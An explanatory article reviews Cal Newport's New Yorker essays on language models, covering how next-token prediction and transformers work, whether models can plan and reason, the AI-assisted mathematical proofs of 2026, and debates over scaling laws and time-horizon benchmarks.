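# Cal Newport's New Yorker essays on language models and the limits of AI progress

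## Newport's essays and their account of how ChatGPT works

Cal Newport is a professor of computer science at Georgetown University and a contributing writer for *The New Yorker*. Since April 2023 he has written a series of essays for the magazine about language models, which are neural networks that companies train to predict the next piece of a text. The models produce long answers by repeating that prediction. The best-known product built on them is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Across the essays, Newport argues that language models are more limited than their makers say, and that a reader who understands how they work will expect less upheaval than the companies have forecast.

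Cal Newport is a computer scientist who researches the theory of distributed systems, which concerns what networks of computers can and cannot work out together under difficult conditions. When he writes about language models, he is writing about a neighbouring field. He is also a founding faculty member of Georgetown's Center for Digital Ethics, though most readers will know him for his books on distraction and work, such as *Deep Work*.

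Newport's essays start with how ChatGPT works and later take up the economy. In *What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have?*, Newport (2023) explained how the program produces its text. *Newport in The New Yorker*, a notice from Georgetown's Center for Digital Ethics, dates the essay to 13 April. A year later, in *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, Newport (2024) asked whether such systems can look ahead. The October 2024 essay was about students who write with AI, as Newport told the podcast host Thompson (2025) in *Will AI Usher In the End of Deep Thinking?*. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) quoted a line about how ChatGPT "mellowed the experience" of writing. Newport then asked, in *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, whether making models larger still makes them better.

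The two most recent essays are about work. The extract from one on RealClearBooks' *Cal Newport* page opens with a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. (An agent is a language model joined to a control program that lets it carry out many steps and use tools.) A follow-up post from January 2026, listed in Personal Learnings' *Reading Room*, is about why they had not. Newport summarizes the other essay in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*

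| Date | Essay | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have? | ChatGPT recombines existing text by matching patterns, and is unlikely to upend the job market in its current form. |
| March 2024 | Can an A.I. Make Plans? | Today's systems struggle to imagine the future, though that may soon change. |
| October 2024 | What Kind of Writer Is ChatGPT? | Working with ChatGPT evens out the effort that writing demands. |
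| August 2025 | What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This? | Progress from ever larger training runs has faltered, and companies now refine the models they have. |
| December 2025 | Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025 | The agents that AI companies forecast for 2025 did not join the workforce. |
| June 2026 | Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It | AI helps people put together small, useful tools and so changes jobs more than it removes them. |

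Newport does not mention a later *New Yorker* essay in any title or opening line of his newsletter, *Study Hacks*, up to 23 November 2026, but he has continued the argument there. In September, Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that simply making language models larger "won't be nearly enough" to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. His view on this has not changed since April 2023, when he wrote that if such a system ever emerged, it would not be a large language model.

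### Building a chatbot out of votes

The 2023 essay contains most of the series' technical explanation. Newport has the reader invent ChatGPT, starting from an experiment that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1948 in "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory. Shannon wrote down the word "the", opened a book at a random page, read until he came to "the", and copied the word after it, which was "head". He then looked for "head" on another random page, copied the word after that, and continued in the same way. The resulting passage begins "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer". It makes no sense as a whole, but short stretches of it are nearly grammatical.

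Matching on more than one word helps a good deal. Newport found a simple program that repeatedly searched the text of *Frankenstein* for the last four words of its own sentence. It produced "I continued walking in this manner for some time" followed by a clause about the daemon's disappointment. But long phrases are rare. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ different four-word sequences, far more than any library contains, so sooner or later the program searches for a phrase that isn't in its source text and has nothing to copy.

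Newport solves this problem by replacing searching with voting. Suppose the program has written "The visitor had a small" and matches on the last three words. It finds every place in the source text where "had a small" occurs and counts each one as a vote for the word that follows. "He had a small window of time to act" is a vote for "window", and "They had a small donation to fund the program" is a vote for "donation".

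Voting on its own changes Shannon's method less than it seems to, because opening a book at random already turns up common continuations more often than rare ones. Shannon was drawing from roughly the same distribution that the votes show in full. Votes are more useful because they can differ in strength, which lets the program use near matches. "Mary had a little lamb" does not contain "had a small", but "had a little" is close enough for "lamb" to get a weak vote.

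Newport gives no numbers, so the counts below are invented for illustration. An exact match is worth one vote, and a match on "had a little" is worth half.

| Next word | Times after "had a small" | Times after "had a little" | Votes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| window | 6 | 2 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 35% |
| suitcase | 4 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 30% |
| lamb | 0 | 8 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 20% |
| donation | 3 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 15% |

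A word's probability is its number of votes divided by the total, here 20. The program then picks a word at random according to these probabilities. "Window" is the most likely choice but comes up only about one time in three. Because the choice is random, a chatbot can also give different answers to the same question.

At this point the program can write natural prose but can't respond to a request. Newport therefore adds rules that detect features of the text and change the votes accordingly. His example is a real ChatGPT prompt for a *Seinfeld* scene in which Jerry has to learn bubble sort, a basic method for putting a list in order. A coarse rule detects "Seinfeld script" and strengthens the votes for words from sitcom scripts. A finer rule detects that the next word belongs to a character's joke in a sitcom script and reserves the strongest votes for words from real jokes in real scripts.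 Because rules combine freely, the program can write about a given topic in a given style. In the invented example, a rule for travel stories that tripled the votes for "suitcase" would raise them from 6 to 18, and the word's share of all votes from 30% to 56%.

Nobody could write all these rules. Some are hard to write even individually, such as a rule for recognizing a sitcom joke or for choosing which books to search for the voice of a 1980s Valley Girl. So the designers had the program find its own rules. It starts with a huge book of random ones. It takes a passage of real text, removes the last word, runs the rest through the rules and compares the resulting guess with the missing word. Given "to be or not to", an untrained program might output "dog". A calculation then adjusts the rules to bring the output a little closer to "be". Newport likens each adjustment to pulling one peg out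 of a Plinko board, the game-show device in which a disk falls through rows of pegs. Removing the peg changes where the disk lands, but only slightly. The program improves by repeating this process an enormous number of times, on text as varied as the public web.

### The parts of a real model

Newport says only that ChatGPT does "something more or less like" this, in condensed and jumbled form. His description is accurate in several respects but misleading in a few, and the differences matter for his later conclusions.

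A real language model works with tokens rather than words. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that Newport describes, has a list of about 50,000 of them. The model can represent any word, because an unfamiliar one, such as a rare surname, breaks down into several tokens on the list. At each step, the model computes a score for every token. These scores are the logarithms of Newport's vote counts. To get probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With 7 votes, "window" would have a score of ln 7, or 1.95. A rule that triples a word's votes adds ln 3, about 1.10, to its score.

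The rule book corresponds to the model's parameters, the numbers by which the network multiplies its input. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Newport's remark that printing them would fill hundreds of thousands of books is about right, since they take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the plain text of a book takes up less than one megabyte. However, the word "rule" overstates what each parameter does. No single parameter is the sitcom-joke rule, and performing that rule's function usually involves a great many parameters, most of which have other functions too.

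The parameters are arranged in layers (96 in GPT-3), and the text passes through the layers in order. Newport compares the process to a game of telephone in which each layer annotates the text for the layers after it. Each layer, technically called a transformer block, consists of an ordinary feed-forward network and a mechanism called self-attention, which the voting story hardly captures.

Consider what a three-word window misses. In "The visitor had a small", the word that most helps to predict the next one is probably "visitor", and it lies outside the window. Self-attention removes that restriction. For every token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query *q* of the current token with the key *k* of each token so far, and turns the products into weights that add up to one:

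weight of token *j* = exp(*q·k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q·k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The layer then adds up the values of all those tokens, each multiplied by its weight. If "visitor" has a large weight when the model is working on the token "small", information about visitors enters the prediction, and "suitcase" becomes more likely relative to "window". "Multi-headed" attention, a term Newport mentions in passing, means a layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Training determines all of this, so no engineer decides which phrases count as similar, as someone would have to in the voting program.

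A larger difference is that the voting program consults its library at every word, while a language model uses its library only during training, to shape its parameters. The running model has no source text and computes the votes by arithmetic alone. It can therefore give sensible scores after a phrase with no close match in its training data, though it can also reproduce passages that appeared there often enough. Newport's conclusion that ChatGPT "copies, manipulates, and pastes together" existing writing is literally true of the voting program, but applying it to the real model requires a separate argument.

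Training also scores the model on the probability it gave to the correct token, whereas the *Hamlet* example suggests something closer to marking an answer right or wrong. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is that probability. If the correct word after "had a small" was "suitcase", at 30%, the penalty is 1.20. An adjustment to the parameters that raises the probability to 31% cuts the penalty to 1.17. So the model learns even when its top guess was right. One adjustment changes practically all the parameters, each in the direction that reduces the penalty. Training uses every word after the first in a passage, so "To be or not to be" supplies five exercises. The model's loss is its average penalty on text it has not seen, and lower is better.

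Newport stresses that the parameters stay fixed once training ends. When a user sends a request, a control program passes the text through the layers, picks one token from the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and passes the longer text through again. Newport describes the model as starting from scratch each time. In practice, engineers store the intermediate results for earlier tokens to save computation, which does not change the method. OpenAI runs many copies of the program at once and splits each copy across several processors because it is too large for the memory of one.

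### What turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT

The account so far describes pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems.

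Newport gave this stage one sentence in 2023, acknowledging that he had skipped "a key innovation" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a step of reinforcement learning that helped the program interact more naturally with people. His 2024 essay gives the starting point more exactly as GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3. OpenAI first had people write good answers to sample prompts, then trained the chatbot further on them. Next, people ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, the chatbot produced answers, the second model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

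Post-training makes the voting picture less accurate than Newport's aside suggests. After pre-training, it is fair to say that a word gets votes because similar texts continued that way. Post-training can also give a word votes because answers containing it earned a high score, even if such answers were rare in the source text. When correct solutions to mathematical or programming problems are rewarded, the rewarded solution may be one that no person has written down.

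By August 2025, post-training had become central to Newport's argument. In a passage that A Learning Day's *What if AI doesn't get much better than this?* (2025) reproduces, he compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it for more speed. In his analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and when pre-training stopped producing more powerful cars, the companies turned to tuning the ones they had. The analogy assumes that post-training is limited, because a tuned car is still the same car. Whether post-training is in fact that limited is an empirical question, which an account of the mechanism can't answer.

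## Can a language model plan and reason?

In 2023 Newport concluded from the word-voting account that ChatGPT only imitates. A year later he made the narrower claim that no language model will ever be able to plan. The narrower claim is the better argument because he attributes a specific inability to a specific feature of the network, so later systems can prove him wrong.

### From imitation to planning

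Newport centered his 2023 argument on a ChatGPT request that had circulated on Twitter. The user wanted instructions, in the style of the King James Bible, for removing a peanut-butter sandwich from a VCR. ChatGPT got the style right but advised prying the sandwich loose with a knife, which won't work well in a narrow slot. Newport argued that the program had no internal model of a stuck sandwich on which to test methods. He added that it keeps no memory of past conversations and applies the same rules to every word, and concluded that it was "more automaton than golem".

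Part of this concerns consciousness, which Newport took to require a constantly updated conception of oneself. Consciousness is separate from ability, since a system could lack it and still work out how to remove the sandwich.

The claim about internal models was already doubtful in 2023. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Othello is much simpler than a kitchen or a VCR, but the experiment shows that learning to predict the next token can produce a model of what the text describes.

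In *Can an A.I. Make Plans?* (March 2024), Newport conceded that GPT-4 does more than mix existing text, and asked what it still could not do. He recounts in a post about the essay that Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research called GPT-4 intelligent in a talk but also showed some odd failures. Given the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92, GPT-4 could not change one number on the left to make the total 106. Bubeck's team also asked for a poem whose last line was the first line with its words in reverse order. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which left it with the ungrammatical last line "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

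Other researchers found that language models had similar trouble with stacking blocks, scheduling shipments and the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models' chess got worse after 20 to 30 moves, when a game has usually moved beyond familiar positions. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 produced a working plan for about 12% of their tasks. Such doubts were common among computer scientists. *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, published by Communications of the ACM, said in its standfirst that nothing in the models' training suggests "any type of principled reasoning".

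Newport attributed all these failures to language models' inability to simulate the future, which each task requires and which people do when they guess how a reply will change the mood of a conversation. A language model makes a single pass through its layers for each token, with no way to try an option, look at the result and go back. Newport wrote that its architecture is "static and feedforward, incapable of recurrence or iteration", and that neither greater size nor more intense training would ever make it capable of true planning.

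Newport thought some AI systems can plan. His example was Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Cicero's planning engine predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far, and worked out a good response. A language model then wrote messages to fit the chosen moves, and filters removed bad messages. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero ranked second among the 19 players who played at least five games. Newport expected progress to come from more systems of this kind, and thought people should watch "how smartly we can combine many different types of digital cognition" rather than the size of any single model.

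### The loop

A reader replied under Newport's own post that the description was "not entirely correct". The model produces each token in a fixed pass, then adds it to the input for the next pass, creating a loop. Newport had described this loop himself in 2023. He left out that the text can hold intermediate results.

The arithmetic puzzle shows the difference. A model that must answer at once has to know which number to change by the time it writes that number. A model that writes out its steps can proceed like this:

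1. The total is 92 and should be 106, so it must rise by 14.
2. Raising the 7 by one adds 4. Since 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5, no whole number works.
3. Raising an 8 by one adds 8. Since 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75, no whole number works here either.
4. Raising the 4 by one adds 7. Since 14 ÷ 7 = 2, the 4 becomes 6.
5. Check: 7 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 42 + 64 = 106.

Every line is easy enough for a single pass, and each pass takes the earlier lines as input. In steps 2 and 3, the model tries a change, works out its effect and rejects it, which is the kind of simulation that Newport said the architecture rules out.

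In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck's team measured how much writing out the steps helps GPT-4 calculate sums of two products, such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. With single-digit numbers, it got 58% right when it answered directly. When asked to write out the steps, it got all of them right, even with numbers up to 40.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved, assuming standard conjectures about computation, that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve some quite simple problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. If the transformer can first write out intermediate steps, and the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it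 performs 96 stages of computation in sequence to produce one token and 96,000 to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters, but it does mean that Newport was right about a single pass through the model and wrong to extend his conclusion to the program that people use.

The reader also suggested giving the model functions for storing notes and deleting its latest tokens, so that it could back out of a dead end. Someone replied that this would be "terribly inefficient" and that the future lay in "ensemble models", with separate engines for language, planning and motivation. They added that this was why OpenAI had hired Noam Brown to run Q*, a project then known mostly through rumour.

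### What Noam Brown's team built

Brown had relevant experience, having built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University before working on Cicero at Meta. Slides from a 2026 lecture for Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS224R, trace a line of thought from games to language models. In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon program Claudico lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands of poker. Its successor, which planned ahead during play, won in 2017. The Go program AlphaGo Zero also needs to search during a game to reach superhuman strength. The slides then address whether language models have any general way to benefit from extra computation when answering, and turn to written chains of reasoning.

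This work led to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the first widely known reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Brown recalled that the path there "was never clear" in an interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm, which introduced him as one of three researchers on the project. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a large-scale reinforcement-learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI has published few details, but the basic method is to reward long written attempts that end in a correct, checkable answer. Habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, then become more common.

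Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that o1 produces one long chain of thought, without the separate search program that many observers at first assumed it contained. *o1 a technical primer* likewise describes a model that uses no explicit search algorithm and learns to search implicitly in the text it writes.

So o1 counts against the forecast more than for it. Newport and the ensemble camp were right that language models needed something like the look-ahead of game-playing programs, and that researchers from that field would supply it. But in Cicero, a separate engine chose the moves and the language model put them into words. In o1, one network both plans and writes, and it learned to plan through training, although Newport had said that no amount of training could make this work.

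### Evidence from inside the network

The loop can't explain everything, because models also seem to look ahead before they have written anything. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a March 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One couplet began with a line ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

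This is planning in a modest sense, since the model writes towards a goal. The reversed-line poem required the same kind of planning. But a couplet is short, and the researchers found planned endings in only about half of the poems they examined.

In *Open Mind*, a rival *New Yorker* essay, Somers (2025) granted that everyday AI tools can be as useless as Clippy, Microsoft's old office assistant, but set out "the case that A.I. is thinking" and cited a neuroscientist who holds that ChatGPT "radically demystifies thinking". He relies on the idea that understanding is a form of compression. A network can't store all the text it trains on, so to predict that text well it has to find the regularities behind it. Newport starts from the same training process and calls the result pattern-matching. Both descriptions can be true, and the dispute is partly about which patterns count as understanding.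 The Othello and rhyme experiments favour Somers, because they found representations of boards and goals that a program would not need if it only remixed text.

### How far the planning goes

Valmeekam's group repeated its tests on an early version of o1 in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The model solved 97.8% of 600 block-stacking problems, while GPT-4 had solved about a third. When the group disguised the same problems by replacing the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, the model solved 52.8%. It solved about 24% of undisguised problems that needed at least 20 moves.

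A year later, a language model matched purpose-built planning software on one test. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues (2025) used 360 tasks from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, a well-established planning program, solved 204. When all names were replaced with random strings, GPT-5 solved 152. Names don't affect a conventional planner, so the drop shows that GPT-5 relied partly on familiar wording, but the 152 tasks it still solved show that it didn't rely on wording alone.

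In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. Frontier models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A commenter on Newport's post about superintelligence had cited the benchmark against him in September.

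Newport has relied on two more sceptical papers, both of which he cited in August 2025. The better known is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues. They tested reasoning models and ordinary language models on four kinds of puzzle, including the Towers of Hanoi, at increasing levels of difficulty. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest versions, and reasoning models did better on the moderately hard ones. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more, and giving them the solution procedure did not help.

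Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test had measured the length of the answer. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Apple's team wanted every move written out. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The table below tests the point about length, assuming ten tokens per move. The last column gives the chance that a model with 99.9% accuracy on each move lists every move correctly.

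| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

Apple's limit of about 64,000 tokens makes a full answer impossible at around 13 disks. But the models were already failing at ten disks, where the full list of moves fits several times over, so the limit can't fully explain the failures. Small errors that accumulate over a long list are a better explanation. Making such errors is different from being unable to plan, since anyone who knows the rule for the Towers of Hanoi has no planning left to do.

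Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) later gave good evidence for this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They supplied the rule, had a language model make one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several attempts. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A control program did much of the work, which Newport could fairly count in his favour.

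The other paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), came from Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University. They trained very small models from scratch to transform strings of letters, for instance by shifting each letter along the alphabet or rotating the string. The models were perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on, but scored close to zero on new combinations of the same operations or strings of a different length, while still writing fluent steps. The researchers called such reasoning "a brittle mirage". The experiment is clean because they knew exactly what the models had seen. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about models that have trained on much of the world's text and then on a vast range of problems. The later performance of those models is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion.

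### The proofs of 2026

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the change to a six-month period. In May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers occur.

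The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits "an internal OpenAI system" with the proof that they can. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the proof took 88 hours. Conover's *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used thousands of agents.

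The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They first confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, compiled, and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the result. Sutherland found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

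Alpöge contributed more than a prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he explains that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right full-scale counterpart. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example concerns a method that Stepanov used on a related problem, bounding the number of solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that vanishes *m* times at each one. If the polynomial has degree *D*, the equation has at most *D*/*m* solutions, so a larger *m* gives a tighter bound. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times, so the proof uses a chain of operations called theta lifts instead. Claude suggested that the chain should have length √*X* for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expected that line to astonish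 other mathematicians.

This proof refutes the 2023 claim that ChatGPT only imitates, if the claim is meant to cover language models in general. Most human proofs can be called recombinations of known mathematics, as this one can, and nobody had written this one before. Alpöge himself calls it a descendant of Stepanov's argument. The 2024 claim that training can never produce true planning is also wrong, unless "true" planning excludes organizing a proof with millions of dependent steps. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics announce a new test each time AI passes the old one. Newport's 2024 claim deserves credit for being specific enough to be proved wrong.

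His forecast about combined systems has proved more accurate, though not in the form he gave it. The Riemann proof needed a mathematician, a language model and a proof checker, Lean. Lean only accepts or rejects steps, so the language model did the planning, which Cicero's designers had given to other software. This is closer to an arrangement that Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the 12% study, proposed in early 2024, in which a language model suggests plans and outside programs check them. A checker is not always necessary, however. OpenAI's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which included Brown, reached a gold-medal score in 2025 with a model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no tools. The team appears in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

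Newport's description of the single pass is also still correct, as is his point that the parameters stay fixed after training. It is less clear whether the models understand what they prove. Mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that the Navier–Stokes solution wasn't teaching them much. That complaint is about what people can learn from the proof, and it doesn't settle what the model represents internally.

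The largest gap in the evidence concerns everyday planning. Williams raises the possibility that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematical problems have exact goals, and there are reliable ways to check whether a model has reached them, both during and after training. Newport's examples from 2024 included deciding whether to move house or have children, and there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for those decisions.

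## Does making language models larger still make them better?

In August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5, Newport turned from how language models work to how fast they improve. For years, companies had improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. In *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argued that this method was no longer making models much better and that no equally effective method had replaced it.

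### From the scaling law to GPT-5

Newport's account begins in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Many specialists then expected that models beyond a certain size would start memorizing their training text and become less useful. Kaplan's team found that models kept improving as they grew, at a rate that followed a simple formula, known as a scaling law. GPT-3 came out within months and GPT-4 in March 2023, each plainly better than the last. Many in the field concluded that larger models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

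Newport cites a November 2024 report in The Information that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, beat earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 specialized chips and got a model not much better than its rivals. Companies then turned to post-training, which Newport compares to tuning a car. He grants that tuning is useful but writes that "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari".

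Newport's main evidence was GPT-5. OpenAI called it "a significant leap in intelligence" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). A YouTube reviewer found that it built a better chess game with Pokémon pieces than an earlier model had, but designed a worse birthday invitation than GPT-4o. Newport accepted that GPT-5 was better at programming, but thought the improvements were narrow, like those of a software update. He told NPR that "it was not a transformative piece of technology", according to Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered*. An article from the University of Edinburgh similarly speculated that GPT-5's new reasoning model might just be a way of making existing models work harder.

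Newport claims less than his title suggests. He says that progress from larger pre-training runs had faltered and that post-training had not made up the difference. The harsher verdicts come from people he quotes, especially Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". If such critics are right, Newport expects "steady but gradual advances". Marcus thinks new techniques could produce AGI as early as the 2030s, and Newport adds that the money going into language models might help pay for those techniques.

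### What the law predicts

Kaplan's team stated the law in terms of loss, the average penalty for a model's predictions. If *C* is the computation used in training, and the designers divide it in the best way between a larger model and more text, then

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%.

| Computation | Loss, relative to the start | Reduction |
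|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.89 | 11% |
| 100 times | 0.79 | 21% |
| 1,000 times | 0.71 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.50 | 50% |

Under the law, each further cut in loss takes much more computation than the one before, which is the opposite of the "aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick" that Newport describes. The curve looks straight only when both axes are logarithmic. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. This is good evidence for Newport's general point that scaling is an expensive way to improve a model, but it weakens his reading of Orion, because the law predicts a modest gain from a much larger model.

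He also writes that GPT-3 was ten times larger than GPT-2. It was about 117 times larger, with 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The mistake probably comes from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, where the factor of ten is relative to the largest earlier model of the same type, a Microsoft model with 17 billion parameters. The improvement Newport remembers therefore took a hundredfold increase in size, and nobody should have expected a tenfold increase to repeat it.

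A small cut in loss can still matter a lot, because loss is an average of logarithms and its effects multiply over a long text. If loss falls from 1.00 to 0.89, the model's probability for the correct token rises by about 12% on average. The probability of a correct 100-token passage rises by a factor of e¹¹, or about 60,000. So abilities might improve sharply even while loss falls slowly, which makes the hockey stick easier to defend as a description of abilities. However, the 2020 formula does not predict which abilities appear at which loss. Newport quotes its discoverers' admission that they lacked "a solid theoretical understanding" of it.

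### A leap in small steps

Newport's essay does not mention that OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was not the next step up in size. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's cool reception is therefore poor evidence about how a larger model would have performed, though it fits Newport's account of companies shifting from making models larger to refining them.

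Interactivist's *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This? (Rolls Eyes)* (2025) grouped the essay with other dismissive arguments of the previous couple of years. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, gave a fuller reply in a podcast interview that autumn. He argued that frequent releases had hidden a large total gain, because people who had used o3 compared GPT-5 with that model and not with GPT-4. He also objected that AI includes more than language models. Newport made the same point in 2026, writing that the systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars have "very little to do with LLMs".

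The argument about small steps is testable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so the horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it spends working.

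The table combines METR's early figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4, the 2025 figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the two most recent estimates from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
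| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

GPT-5's horizon was only about 50% longer than o3's, which helps to explain the disappointment. But it was nearly 30 times longer than GPT-4's, not far short of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so Labenz's reply holds up on this measure. However, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so part of the rise from 5 minutes to over 2 hours was easier than the nearly 30-fold increase suggests.

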